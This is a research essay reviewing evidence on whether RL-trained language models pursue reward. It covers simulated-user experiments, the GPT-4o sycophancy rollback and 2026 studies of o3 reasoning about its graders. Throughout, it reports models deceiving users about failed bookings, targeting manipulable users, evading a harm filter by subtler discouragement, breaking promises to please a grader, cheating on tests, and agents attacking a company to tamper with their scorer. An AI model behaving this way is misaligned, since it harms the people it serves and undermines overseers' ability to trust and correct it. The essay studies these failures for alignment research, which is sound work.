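Whether a trained system pursues reward also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is built to pursue predicted reward. Turner accepts that some algorithms might produce reward optimizers, and says he hasn't analyzed agents built from pretrained language models. That is a large gap, because pretraining exposes those models to a great deal of text about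 reward and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

### What each update does

Uesato and colleagues define incentives as properties of the learning algorithm, so they don't have to decide what goals a network has. An algorithm has aligned *convergence incentives* if its policies converge to one that earns the highest true approval, and aligned *update incentives* if, in every state, its average update never lowers the expected true approval.

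Turner's objection affects the first kind, because Uesato and colleagues define it without considering exploration and generalization. The objection doesn't affect the second kind, because that kind concerns the direction in which training pushes a network from its current behavior.

The plan A example shows the difference. Let the signal-maximizing assistant ask the leading question with probability p, and let one parameter set the log-odds of asking it. With ordinary policy gradients and a step size of 0.1, each update raises the parameter on average by

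0.1 × p × (1 − p) × (9.8 − 8)

An assistant that starts by asking the leading question 10% of the time needs about 75 updates to ask it 50% of the time. One that starts at 0.1% needs about 5,600, and one that never asks it will never learn to. All three have the same optimal policy, so these differences don't appear in an analysis of optimal agents.

Turner therefore disagrees with Uesato and colleagues less than it first appears. Both accept that training strengthens behavior that gets reward, including misleading behavior, even in a network with no concept of a rater. Their dispute matters more in new situations, such as when the network believes nobody will rate it. A network that learned to please raters may then behave very differently from one that learned to do the task, and the direction of past updates doesn't determine which of them training produced.

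### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to get a thumbs up from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and their ratings. In each round, the model held many conversations, and the researchers selected the best- and worst-rated ones. They then used a training method called KTO to make the model behave more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones. The next round began with the updated model.

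They built four environments:

| Environment | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | She badly wants to do something harmful, such as using drugs | Encourage her |
| Booking-assistance | She wants a booking, but the booking tool fails and she can't see the error | Claim that it worked, talk her out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
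| Action-advice | She is unsure whether to do something harmful, and enjoys it if she does | Leave out the risks, so that she is more likely to do it |
| Political-questions | She asks about a politicized topic | Agree strongly with her, however extreme her view |

The false booking confirmations resemble the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. In both cases the person rates what she can see, and the system scores better by hiding a failure.

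The model behaved well at the start, apart from some cases in action-advice. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. KTO has no special way to explore, so it can only learn from variation in the answers the model already gives. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this was enough, and suggest that the method is good at finding small changes to harmless answers that raise the rating. A series of such changes, each rated slightly higher than the last, can lead a model to behavior it would never have produced at first. Turner is right that agents don't explore everything, but these agents reached harmful behavior without doing so.

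In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. This is especially unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people who ask for help would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into two groups, only one of which, the *gameable* users, would reward harmful encouragement. The model could read notes from earlier conversations that described each user's character.

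Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the other 98% sensible advice. In one example, a chef worried about his anger toward his staff and his wife has two nearly identical conversations with the model. It praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes when the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance when they described him as gullible. This result makes sense, since a model can only get the highest average rating by treating the two groups differently.

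In further tests, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. The model could also learn to tell the groups apart by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in the first message, or, when the first messages didn't differ, by how a user responded in a second exchange. This was slightly harder in some of the tests. How well a model can target people will depend on how much information it can get about them. Williams and colleagues note that this makes user feedback riskier than the ratings of paid annotators, because a model generally has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it.

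The researchers also gave some models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning. Some of the reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but far more often training had shifted it toward justifying whatever had been rewarded. This suggests that feedback can teach a model to manipulate users without teaching it to plan the manipulation, although written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer.

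The study used simulated ratings, and its prompts determined which users would reward which behavior, so it can't indicate how many real people would. The 2% result does show that a system can learn the behavior even when few users reward it.

### Mitigations that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried continued safety training. They mixed standard safety data into every round, and in therapy-talk it made little difference to harmful behavior even when it supplied up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on public benchmarks:

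| Therapy-talk model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

On these benchmarks, where higher scores mean worse behavior, the model that targeted 2% of its users scored no higher than the original. The model trained with extra safety data scored lower than the original, although it still encouraged users to harm themselves. A benchmark that doesn't contain the cues of a gameable user won't trigger the behavior the model learned.

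The second mitigation was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best. In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking. For example, it suggested that a user worried about subtitles try a shorter film before buying a festival pass. This would be much harder for a reviewer to recognize as an attempt to hide a technical failure.

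The detector in REALab failed in a similar way, when an agent trained against it found forms of tampering that the detector missed. The filter also failed because it left borderline conversations in the training data. In therapy-talk and political-questions it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones. Better filtering would have to catch the first small steps toward harm, which are the hardest to judge.

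### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

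OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The models' memory of users may also have contributed. The episode supports the worry about user ratings, but OpenAI didn't isolate their share of the effect.

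User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users, whose ratings and choices suggested that they liked the new version. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. If people rate flattery highly, a trial that counts their ratings will approve a model that training has taught to flatter them. The trial can't independently check the training because it contains the same error.

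OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could reduce flattery that people soon regret. But examples from Carroll and colleagues show that a system that optimizes satisfaction over a longer period can gain more by changing what satisfies people. OpenAI's later account adds remedies that don't rely on users' ratings, such as tests for sycophancy before release and a commitment to block a launch over concerns that testers can't quantify.

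### Models that reason about their graders

Around the same time as Williams and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied whether models learn to convince people that their wrong answers are right. Williams and colleagues describe Wen and colleagues' result as initial evidence that such incentives operate with human annotators. Studies in 2026 examined whether a trained model comes to act on its beliefs about its automated grader, the program or model that scores its answers during reinforcement learning.

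In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, their term for written reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored when this isn't part of the scenario. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming increased over that stage on tests of both engineering ability and alignment. In one environment it rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. Successful reward hacking remained rare throughout, which shows that a model can come to think more about graders without learning to cheat them very often.

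Later alignment training had mixed effects. In an impossible coding task that tests whether the model falsely claims success, the share of answers with reasoning about graders fell only from 62.1% before this training to 58.3% in the released model. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet determine whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response, doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

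Reading a model's reasoning is thus a weak test of what drives it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead change what the model believes about its grader and observe whether its behavior changes. Their method works like this:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a grader with one preference and users with the opposite one. For instance, the grader might prefer one style of writing loops in code and the users another.
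2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses a given style.

Between the two conditions, a copy that follows the grader will change its style in the opposite direction from a copy that follows the users. The researchers need the opposing preference because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. An early version of the method without this preference couldn't identify whom a model had been trained to please. They also train the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, since a capable model may treat a stated preference as a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please a company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the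 method identified the right target each time.

They then applied the method to the saved versions of o3. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders at OpenAI who prefer honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
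|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

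This is the best evidence so far against a strong reading of Turner's claim. In the last column of the table, the late version usually gave up the task because it believed honesty would be rewarded, although it also believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. That comes close to Turner's test of preferring reward to the task. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Following a grader's supposed preference is also different from taking over the grading. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues that used a training sequence designed to lead models from flattery to tampering with their own reward. The study found this progression only in very rare cases.

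The tests on o3 also used versions without safety training and tasks that mostly involved code. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favored one party.

A model that follows its grader is harder to correct. If developers penalize a bad answer, a model that tries to do what they intend might conclude that it misunderstood them, but one that follows the grader may conclude only that the grader penalizes that kind of answer in that kind of situation. The second model treats feedback as evidence of what the grader rewards, which may differ from what anyone wants. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training could then improve the model's behavior in the tested situations but generalize poorly beyond them.

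### Task scorers are a different kind of feedback

Models also act against their graders more directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern AI agents often cheat on automated tests of their work, sometimes despite instructions not to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason the agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how their task's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

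A task scorer checks a result against a rule and, unlike a person giving feedback, has no beliefs or preferences for an agent to change. These cases are evidence that trained systems will interfere with the process that scores them, which is one form of reward tampering, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a system would flatter or mislead a person to raise her rating.

The fact that a system cheats isn't enough to determine why. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes training that rewards the wrong behavior from a system that games a task it is given. An agent might cheat on a test because earlier training rewarded cheating, or because a sound reward taught it to be persistent and it keeps trying after honest methods run out. A more accurate reward would address the first cause but might strengthen the second.

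### Comparing the two approaches directly

None of these experiments compares a model trained to maximize its ratings with one trained to treat the same ratings as evidence, on a task where the model can influence the rater. REALab compared ordinary approval with decoupled approval, and MONA compared ordinary with myopic training, so all of those agents maximized some form of score. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero to pursue a hidden goal but did not compare it with an assistant trained by RLHF. The closest comparisons are small. Armstrong and colleagues put two versions of the child in a grid of twelve squares, and Lang and colleagues used four simple cases to compare standard RLHF with a version that has a correct model of what the person sees.

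The booking environment from Williams and colleagues would suit a larger comparison, because the researchers always know whether the booking went through. A model trained to maximize ratings learns that users like to hear that it did. A system that treats ratings as evidence, and whose human model includes the fact that users can't see the error, would take a thumbs up as a sign that they want the booking, and would gain nothing from claiming that a failed booking succeeded. Researchers could then make the human model gradually less accurate, for instance by assuming that some users can see the error, and measure how inaccurate it has to be before the second system misleads people as often as the first.
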